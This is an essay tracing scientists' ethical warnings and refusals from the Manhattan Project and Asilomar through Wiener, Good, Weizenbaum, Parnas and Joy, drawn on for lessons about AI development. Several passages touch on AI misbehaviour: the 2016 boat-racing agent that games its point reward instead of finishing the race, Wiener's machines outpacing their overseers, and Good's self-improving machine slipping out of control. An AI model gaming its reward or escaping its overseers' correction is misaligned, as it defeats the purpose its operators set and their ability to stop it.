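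The story has come up again in the debate about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. This is unfair to the physicists, who had looked into the danger about three years earlier and found good reasons to dismiss it. A fairer complaint is that they relied on theory without measurements, and that those who checked the danger also wanted to build the bomb. AI companies that assess the risks of their own models have the same conflict of interest.

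Whether AI progress could run away also depends on the strength of a feedback loop. But the physicists could assume the worst plausible value for every unknown and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody can do that for automated AI research, because there are no agreed limits for the quantities involved and no well-tested theory that connects them.

### The people who built the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote some forty years later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat didn't vouch for the exact words. When it became evident towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked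 to leave.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His colleagues stayed most often out of curiosity. They wanted to see whether their predictions were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, which took place three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

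His departure had no visible effect on the project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file was worthless, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his colleagues never had to respond to his argument. People who resign from AI companies can usually give their reasons publicly.

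The scientists in Chicago objected as a group. They had finished much of their share of the work by 1945, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that this gave them more time for second thoughts than people had at Los Alamos. On 2 June, Compton briefed them on the conclusions of the government's committee on atomic policy. The briefing prompted a burst of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later, a group of seven chaired by the physicist James Franck, and including Szilard, finished its report.

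In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they had a duty to speak, though they claimed no expertise in politics, because they were a small group who knew of a danger that the rest of mankind did not. They argued that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but that they could not do the same because this danger was too great.

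The Franck Report argued mostly about strategy. It said secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts and other countries might catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.) It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. It therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. Even if an agreement was hopeless, it said, the United States should wait, because using the bomb would start the race sooner. It didn't rule out dropping the bomb on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

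Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, who advised the government's committee, replied that they couldn't suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions. In July Szilard organised a petition to President Truman, which about 70 scientists signed, but it didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Franck's group foresaw much of what happened after the war, but they finished their report only five weeks before the Trinity test. By then they had to answer the argument that Congress would want results for the money it had spent. AI companies have also spent enormous sums, and their staff may find it easier to object before the next data centre is built than after.

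When Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", he was referring to their part in creating the atomic bomb. He thought radar had done more to decide the war, but that the bomb troubled physicists far more because it "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals", and because they had suggested it and urged governments to build it. He still held that a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of science, though he thought it "a tragic naivete" to expect this to ensure that people used the results well. In practice he went beyond this responsibility, and by 1949 he opposed building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The government cited his reluctance against him when it took away his security clearance in 1954.

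Others decided for themselves whom they would help. In a letter published in 1947, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give one of his papers to a researcher at an aircraft company. Rotblat moved into medical physics and began working with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In 1955 they and other scientists issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which called on governments to prevent nuclear weapons from doing more harm. It led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control.

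*The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999) lists the treaties that Pugwash worked towards, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 limits on missile defences. Governments had their own reasons to sign, so it is hard to know how much credit the scientists deserve. The Nobel committee thought they deserved a good deal, and gave Rotblat and Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize. Rotblat wanted science graduates to take an oath like the one doctors take, and national academies to set up committees that would examine research projects for possible long-term harm. He admitted that he wasn't sure he had learned enough himself, and that he might do the same again in a similar war.

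Pugwash could bring the two sides of the Cold War together because scientists trusted each other more than their governments did, and because everyone had seen what the bomb could do. AI researchers also have colleagues and former classmates in rival countries, but they disagree about whether the worst dangers are real, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has demonstrated them.

### Recombinant DNA

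Biologists also learned that their research could be used to make weapons. The American military built on the work of the botanist Arthur Galston to develop Agent Orange, the chemical it sprayed in Vietnam. Galston and others campaigned against the spraying, and President Nixon ordered an end to it in 1970. Galston had once believed that scientists could avoid contributing to harm by avoiding dangerous projects. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* records his later conclusion about research, that a scientist has to "remain involved with it to the end".

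In the early 1970s, scientists faced a different danger, which came from the experiments themselves. Recombinant DNA methods let researchers move genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist, had prepared to put the DNA of a virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus can infect people and had been tentatively linked to cancer, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and helped persuade Berg to stop. They feared that the new bacteria would infect someone in the laboratory and spread.

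Scientists then became concerned about the whole method, not just one experiment. After they discussed the hazards at a 1973 conference chaired by the molecular biologist Maxine Singer, she and several colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, which Berg led. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists appear to have kept to this moratorium, although it was voluntary.

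In February 1975 about 140 experts met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier work called for sealed cabinets, special air systems and restricted entry. They also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a safeguard against mistakes. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears had been excessive.

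Berg's colleagues saw a possible danger before anyone was hurt and changed how a whole field worked, though this delayed some experiments by several months. They had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Scientists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived. A company that trains AI models with its own money does not answer to a public funder, and it profits by releasing those models. AI researchers have still borrowed from the biologists. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the grades used for dangerous microbes, and AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017.

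Critics complained that the 1975 meeting had left out the largest questions. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and nearly all the participants were scientists, though some lawyers and journalists attended. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Berg replied that they had only a few days to decide an urgent question, whether the experiments were safe enough to resume. Altering human genes was still a distant prospect, and a debate about it might have left them with no agreement on anything.

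This is a good defence of the agenda, but it is less convincing about who was invited. People who live near a laboratory have an interest in its safety, however technical the discussion. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend some of the riskier experiments, and appointed a panel of local residents who were not specialists in the field to study the matter. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

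## Warnings and refusals in computing, 1947 to 1999

In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give a paper to an aircraft company. He had spent part of the war working on a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Such a gun depends on feedback, which means it measures the results of its own actions and corrects them. Wiener called the study of control and communication in machines and animals cybernetics, and much early thinking about intelligent machines came out of it.

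In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to give a copy of his paper to a man working on guided missiles. By custom, scholars gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki this was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He disliked military secrecy just as much, because he expected it to make scientists irresponsible. He therefore meant to decide for himself what to hold back: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." Bronowski later defended a scientist's right to refuse work on weapons, but not a right to keep inventions from an elected government. Wiener claimed both rights, saying he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse.

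He knew that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and he called his refusal a protest *pro forma*. He published the refusal so that other scientists could think about what they would do. In one response from the American far left, Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called it "an honorable act" but "of limited utility", and thought that critics with lower moral standards reasoned more consistently.

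### The factory without employees

According to *Norbert Wiener* in The New York Review of Books, Wiener decided after the atomic bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry, and to spend much of his time educating the public. In 1949 a large corporation asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. Wiener didn't name the company, but later accounts identify it as General Electric.

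He turned it down and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. In the letter, republished online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he set out the advice he would have given. A cheap, fast computer could take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, move machinery in response, and check the result. This would lead to a car assembly line without workers. He guessed that disastrous unemployment would follow in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away and companies rushed to replace them.

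Wiener saw that a refusal would achieve little by itself, because it was "merely a question of time" before other people gave the company the same idea. He offered to help Reuther's union either get into the business first and use the profits for the benefit of labour, or try to suppress the technology altogether. Reuther was interested and the two men later met, but the union did neither.

Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that managers who might once have dismissed Wiener as an alarmist were also taking his warning seriously. But his forecast was wrong. The Korean War began within a year of the letter, and American unemployment averaged less than 7 per cent in every year of the next two decades. According to Samuel (1981), one reason was that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, and how much even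 menial factory work depends on vision.

### The purpose put into the machine

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who made that criticism, had written the checkers (draughts) program that gave Wiener his best evidence for a more general warning. Wiener gave the warning in a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His example was a checkers program. As Wiener described it, the program scored each legal move by a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit those that had ended in a win. After ten to twenty hours of this,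 it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped "the completely effective control" of its maker.

The next step in the argument was about speed. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late. Similarly, a driver who reacts slowly may hit the wall even though the brakes work.

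Learning makes this worse, because the designer no longer knows why the machine does what it does. Wiener compared the designer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Someone in charge of a fast machine might likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory with a program to maximise production. By the time the owner realises that the factory should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

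Wiener argued that if people can't correct a machine while it runs, they have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of ...". He feared that someone would train a machine to fight a nuclear war and, since nobody could give it experience of a real one, would have it play war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

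In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener considered engineers' usual safeguard, a failsafe device that makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought this worked well against dangers that engineers already understood but was of very little use against others. He also suspected that some people wanted to hand decisions to machines to escape blame for disasters.

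Wiener ended his 1960 article by discussing scientists. He had argued that a machine can be too fast for the person controlling it, but he thought science had the opposite problem of being too slow. He compared fifty years of its development to a day in a person's life. Scientists therefore seldom live to see where their work leads and can't correct their course by watching the results. They have to imagine the results instead, by looking ahead at history, which Wiener called "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable". He accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he didn't think this justified using every new power as fast as possible.

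Wiener partly answered the objection that nobody can foresee the uses of research. He agreed that scientists would foresee them badly, but saw this as a reason to try harder. He didn't explain what scientists should do when they foresaw uses they disliked.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from those by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who disagreed, he argued, had to believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

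Samuel was right that a learning program follows its rules, but most of Wiener's argument doesn't require a machine with a will, and his bottle factory doesn't have one. The problem arises from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can write every rule and still not know what the rules will produce. OpenAI published a clear example in 2016. Its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets, caught fire, and never finished the course, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did.

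The point about speed has also held up, even for software that doesn't learn. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in some 45 minutes while the staff, who had the legal authority and physical means to switch it off, tried to work out what was wrong.

Wiener missed an important problem with systems that learn from examples. Such a system may pick up a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training, and then even a perfect statement of the purpose is not enough. Wiener assumed that a machine would have whatever purpose people put into it, so that the difficulty lay in stating the purpose well.

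Samuel never changed his mind. In 1981 P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on one of the earlier papers. Samuel replied that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". That was a fair description of the record at the time, since computers had done a great deal of good and few of them learned anything. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had once thought machines unlikely to take over translation or transcribe speech in the near future, and so had underestimated computers in some respects.

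### Good's intelligence explosion

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, credits Wiener with identifying the problem of purpose and I. J. Good with identifying a further danger, that machines might improve themselves so rapidly that people lose control. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

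I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion was bound to follow once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, but whether it would depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each generation then needs half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … years, which never reaches two, so any number of generations fits into two years. If each generation instead needs one and a half times as long, because the easy improvements have gone, the tenth takes about 38 years. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which happens. In practice, new chips and experiments also take time, however clever the designer is.

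Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does, but Bookmate gives the full sentence. The condition covers what Wiener had worried about, and Good proposed relying on the machine itself to solve that problem.

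He had less to say about whether anyone should build it. He opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early, and most of the rest is about how brains might store meaning and memories. He had written more about the social effects in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he expected scientific progress to become explosive, human scientists perhaps to play a lesser role, and robots to cause unemployment. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two would presumably decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and called it "cheap at the price".

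The paper's tone is playful, and Good admitted that he might be wrong. Still, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, and he wrote far more about its design than about what to do if it weren't docile. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) describes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He had come to believe that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

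### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about much simpler programs. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what a person typed and turning them into questions, without understanding any of it. If someone mentioned their mother, it might print a question about their family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who were developing a similar program, suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour.

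Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that there are things computers ought not to do, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". He ruled out two kinds of project. He called the first kind obscene, and it included any attempt to replace a person with a computer where the job requires respect, understanding and love, as he thought a therapist's does. The second kind was projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, at least when they met no pressing human need. His example was speech recognition, which the American military had been paying for. He could think of no urgent problem it would solve, and he feared that governments would use it to listen to telephone calls.

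John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it "moralistic and incoherent" and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by authorities. If people may condemn research as obscene without saying exactly what is wrong with it, somebody in power can use the same word to stop research they merely dislike. McCarthy thought that using computers as therapists would be moral if they cured people, but he doubted that computer science was advanced enough yet.

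McCarthy and Weizenbaum could have agreed about everything computers were able to do in 1976 and still disagreed about which uses were right. McCarthy wanted to judge a use by its results. Weizenbaum thought that a patient or a defendant is owed the attention of another human being, so it would be wrong to use a program instead, even one that gave excellent results.

McCarthy had the stronger argument about obscenity, because disgust is no reason for anyone who doesn't feel it. Weizenbaum's other test is harder to dismiss. It resembles the ordinary duty not to take unreasonable risks with other people, applied where nobody can calculate the risk. Speech recognition shows both the test's usefulness and how it can go wrong. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that American intelligence agencies were turning intercepted calls into searchable text, much as Weizenbaum had feared.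 He had looked ahead, as Wiener asked, but he saw the harm much more clearly than the good. He was wrong that there was no need for the technology. Deaf people now follow conversations through automatic captions, and people who can't use their hands write by speaking.

### Missile defence

Concern about nuclear war led computer scientists to form their first lasting organisation on responsibility for the consequences of their work, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It grew out of an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1981. Terry Winograd of Stanford, who had written one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s, was a founding member and later president.

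In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA), announced a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on military AI, including a self-driving vehicle and a system to help commanders manage battles. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) objected that war is full of unanticipated situations, which computers handle worst. Smith liked to cite an incident of October 1960, when an American warning system in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. The equipment was working as intended, but its designers had not accounted for radar reflections from the moon.

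President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 its managers invited David Parnas, an authority on software engineering, to join a $1,000-a-day panel on the computing it would need. Parnas had long advised the US Navy and had no objection to military work, but he resigned within weeks and sent the managers a set of short essays on why nobody could ever trust the software.

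He began by arguing that a few tests reveal less about software than about most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a tiny change in a program's input can make it behave completely differently. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion combinations, and a missile shield would have vastly more conditions. Large programs therefore become reliable mainly through use, as people run into errors and programmers correct them.

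A missile shield couldn't improve in that way. Its designers would have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy would try to mislead them. Nobody could test the system realistically. Its first real use would last perhaps 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to fix anything, and parts of it would be under attack throughout. Parnas didn't think AI would help. The expert systems of the day relied on rules of thumb that their programmers had found by trial and error, and he considered them less predictable than ordinary software.

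Parnas thought that nobody could know beforehand whether the shield would work, so the United States would have to keep its missiles and the Soviet Union would build more. He never claimed that it would certainly fail. The rest of the panel concluded that a less tightly coordinated system was feasible, but Parnas was not persuaded.

Wiener had refused because he thought guided missiles were wrong, and anyone who disagreed with his politics could ignore him. Parnas shared the stated aim of the project and explained why it would fail, so supporters had to answer him on technical grounds. More than 6,000 academics, many of them physicists, also pledged to take no money from the programme. The government never built the shield that Reagan had described, though the cost, the physics of the weapons and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than Parnas's argument about the software.

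### Why AI research changed so little

These warnings and refusals had little effect on the people building AI. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research, concludes that early AI researchers largely neglected long-term ethical and safety concerns because they thought the risks of autonomous AI were distant. The survey doesn't support this broad judgement with a count of papers, but the judgement fits how little came of the warnings.

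Money may be one reason AI researchers neglected the consequences of their work. From the early 1960s ARPA paid for most of the work at the leading American AI laboratories, including McCarthy's, and Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA on an ARPA-funded computer system. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reports Wiener's complaint that wartime projects had swept up young scientists who were not yet in a position to work freely. Parnas found that some colleagues who doubted the missile shield still wanted its money for research they enjoyed. Researchers in that position have a motive not to ask what the sponsor wants. But ARPA's early managers gave researchers great freedom, and researchers neglected the consequences just as much where the military mattered less. In Britain a civilian research council paid for much of the work. When the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the council in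 1973, the argument was about whether AI had achieved enough to deserve the money.

Lighthill thought that AI research had mostly failed to deliver what it promised, and funding fell. Most historians of the field would probably agree that disappointments of this kind did more than military money to make the warnings look foolish.

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Neither his prediction nor Good's, which was for 1978, came true. Another boom, in expert systems, collapsed in the late 1980s, and some researchers stopped calling their own work "artificial intelligence". People who then warned about machines that outthink humans sounded like the promoters who had embarrassed the field.

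Researchers could also say, truthfully, that their systems were too weak to take over anything. A programmer in 1985 whose software diagnosed blood infections was not negligent for ignoring the intelligence explosion. But this defense didn't address the fear of Weizenbaum and Parnas that people would trust machines with jobs the machines couldn't do. A weak program in charge of a warning system is more dangerous than a good one. The defense could also be used indefinitely, because nobody had said how capable a system would have to be before its makers should start to worry.

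The people who worried about consequences tended to leave AI research or had never been part of it. Wiener avoided the field's sponsors, Weizenbaum became its critic, Winograd moved into designing software for people to use, and Parnas had never been an AI researcher. Less concerned colleagues therefore did most of the training of students. Students who were concerned also had little they could do. Biologists in the 1970s could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but Wiener offered no experiment to test his warning about the purposes given to machines.

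In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, who were building software agents to carry out instructions on a computer, published a paper subtitled "a call to arms" on how to keep such agents from doing harm. An agent told to free some disk space, for example, might delete files its owner needed. They proposed rules that would forbid certain changes and require the agent to undo others when it had finished. The problem resembled that of Wiener's bottle factory, but was small enough for a student to program. Few colleagues took up the work, and the larger question got a wide hearing only in 2000, when Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, raised it in a magazine.

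## Whether to plan for changes that may never come

Early warnings about a technology rest on little evidence, but by the time there is more, it may be too late to do much. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology has often become "part of the whole economics and social fabric" and is very hard to control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the passage.

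*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adapt to a technology and those who benefit from it resist changes. A city council that had known in 1910 what cars would do to its streets could have planned for them, but by 1960 thousands of its voters lived in houses they could reach only by car.

The team with the cheaper way to train AI models has the same problem. They could keep the method to themselves today, but they don't know whether it will do much harm. In two years they may know, but by then every AI company may have the method.

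### Joy's proposal to give up research

Bill Joy had once dropped a worry of this kind. In 1989 he told a conference on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, that "we can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues". Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to writing software for the internet. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. The next summer a physicist told him that electronic parts made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, but he now thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot.

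In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the essay that came out of this, Joy (2000) discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because each might produce something that copies itself. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ can spread, and so might a microscopic machine that builds more of itself out of whatever it touches, a possibility nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Companies were developing these technologies to sell, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Joy feared that knowledge alone would one day be enough to cause mass destruction.

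Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them because he thought developing them would be at least as dangerous. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Inspectors would have to check companies' laboratories and computers while protecting their trade secrets. Scientists would have to adopt a code like the doctors' oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy believed that his own work on more reliable software made the world safer, and said he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite.

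Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty extended to other countries. The precedent is mixed because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next twenty years. But the American decision didn't depend on Soviet honesty. As Joy tells it, the United States realised that these weapons would take a huge effort to create but very little to copy, so terrorists and hostile states would end up with them. A company that might train a dangerous AI model has a similar reason for caution, since a thief can copy the finished model with almost no effort.

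Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he opposed giving up whole fields. Many separate projects arrive at nanotechnology by making things smaller, so there is no single programme to cancel. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the least responsible people with a monopoly on it. It would also mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody was working on the new treatments. Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a promise by nanotechnologists never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

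In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called relinquishment a utopian fantasy because six billion people would not agree to it. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. More argued that if responsible countries alone gave up the research, they would be disarming themselves, so he wanted open societies to speed it up and work harder on defences. He also counted delay as a harm, since people die every day of diseases and old age that the technologies might one day prevent.

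Joy's proposal would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to look inside every biotechnology firm and software company in the world. More's alternative of speeding up technology would give attackers more to misuse. It would help only if defenders gained more than attackers did, and More offered no evidence that they would.

Other critics doubted the forecasts. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists in the 1950s predicted a nuclear power plant in every home when industrial plants were barely past the design stage, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a later version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) blamed such predictions on tunnel vision, arguing that prophets look only at the technology and forget that society also affects where it goes. Joy's own forecasts have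 a mixed record. Molecular electronics did not become enormously lucrative by 2010, and nobody has built the self-copying machines he thought likely within twenty years. His date of 2030 for intelligent machines has held up much better.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed about a specific case. In 2005 they wrote together in *The New York Times* that scientists had been wrong to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus on the internet. Joy also tried to write a book about dangerous technologies. According to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, he became convinced he could achieve more by investing in technology, and joined a venture capital firm.

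### Nordmann's objection

Nanotechnology soon attracted ethicists, some of whom wrote about brain implants that read thoughts and treatments that abolish ageing. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) accused them of misleading readers. He argued that they began with an "if" about a remote technology and ended with a "then" about what needs attention now, so that readers forgot the technology was hypothetical.

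Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. If doctors could prevent ageing altogether, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann accepted this, but he thought enthusiasts dropped the "if" and treated anyone who doubted that the research would succeed as an accomplice to murder. Readers of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can similarly become so interested in what an ultraintelligent machine would do that they forget to ask whether anyone can build one.

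Graphs also make it easier to forget that a future technology is hypothetical. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through a computer by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. If the speed kept growing at that rate, according to the minutes, it might approach that of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that no trend leads from choosing letters to transmitting thoughts, because nobody knows whether a thought is a thing in the brain that a machine could find.

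Later results partly support both sides. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, so the extrapolation was only slightly too optimistic. But the implants pick up the brain's instructions for moving the mouth and can't read thoughts in general, so Nordmann's distinction still holds.

His main complaint was that philosophers were wasting ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource, on mind-reading machines while neglecting the electrodes that doctors were already putting into people's brains. These electrodes can relieve tremors and severe depression, and can change someone's mood at the flick of a switch. He contrasted this with the response to global warming, where people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than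 asking for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also attacked a passage about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, and compared it to creationists' demand for equal treatment on the grounds that biologists can't prove evolution beyond all doubt.

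Nordmann was right that ignorance isn't evidence. Bostrom's reasoning would have applied equally well to self-copying nanomachines, which haven't appeared. But Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which requires much less evidence than rebuilding the economy around it. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", but twenty years later AI systems were writing most of the code at a leading AI company.

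Nordmann did offer a test for reasonable extrapolations that doesn't require judging how likely the future is. The test is whether the vision already underlies funded research. Automated AI research would have failed it in 1965 but easily passes in 2026, since companies are spending money on it and reporting their progress. So someone who accepts all of Nordmann's criticisms can still think AI researchers ought to ask about automated AI research.

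Two years later, Nordmann and Rip (2009) added in *Mind the gap revisited* that ethicists make a fantastic application sound more credible by discussing it, which is one reason the most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate. They wanted people to check the quality of promises before debating their consequences.

Speculation has done some damage. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, report that Eric Drexler, the engineer who described the gray goo scenario in 1986, came to wish he had never coined the term, because fear of it was interfering with ordinary research. He had also concluded that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. But preparing for a change can still be useful when it comes later than expected. The Human Genome Project spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader,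 Francis Collins, imagined that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on patients' genes, which mostly didn't happen. King and colleagues think the early work was worthwhile anyway, because it helped people write guidelines and laws on the use of genetic information.

### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that some possible futures would be very good or very bad, and that people can pursue or avoid them only if somebody first works out which are which. If ethicists stick to current problems, she argued, scientists will choose their direction without guidance. She thought the amount of speculation was a distraction, and that people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good.

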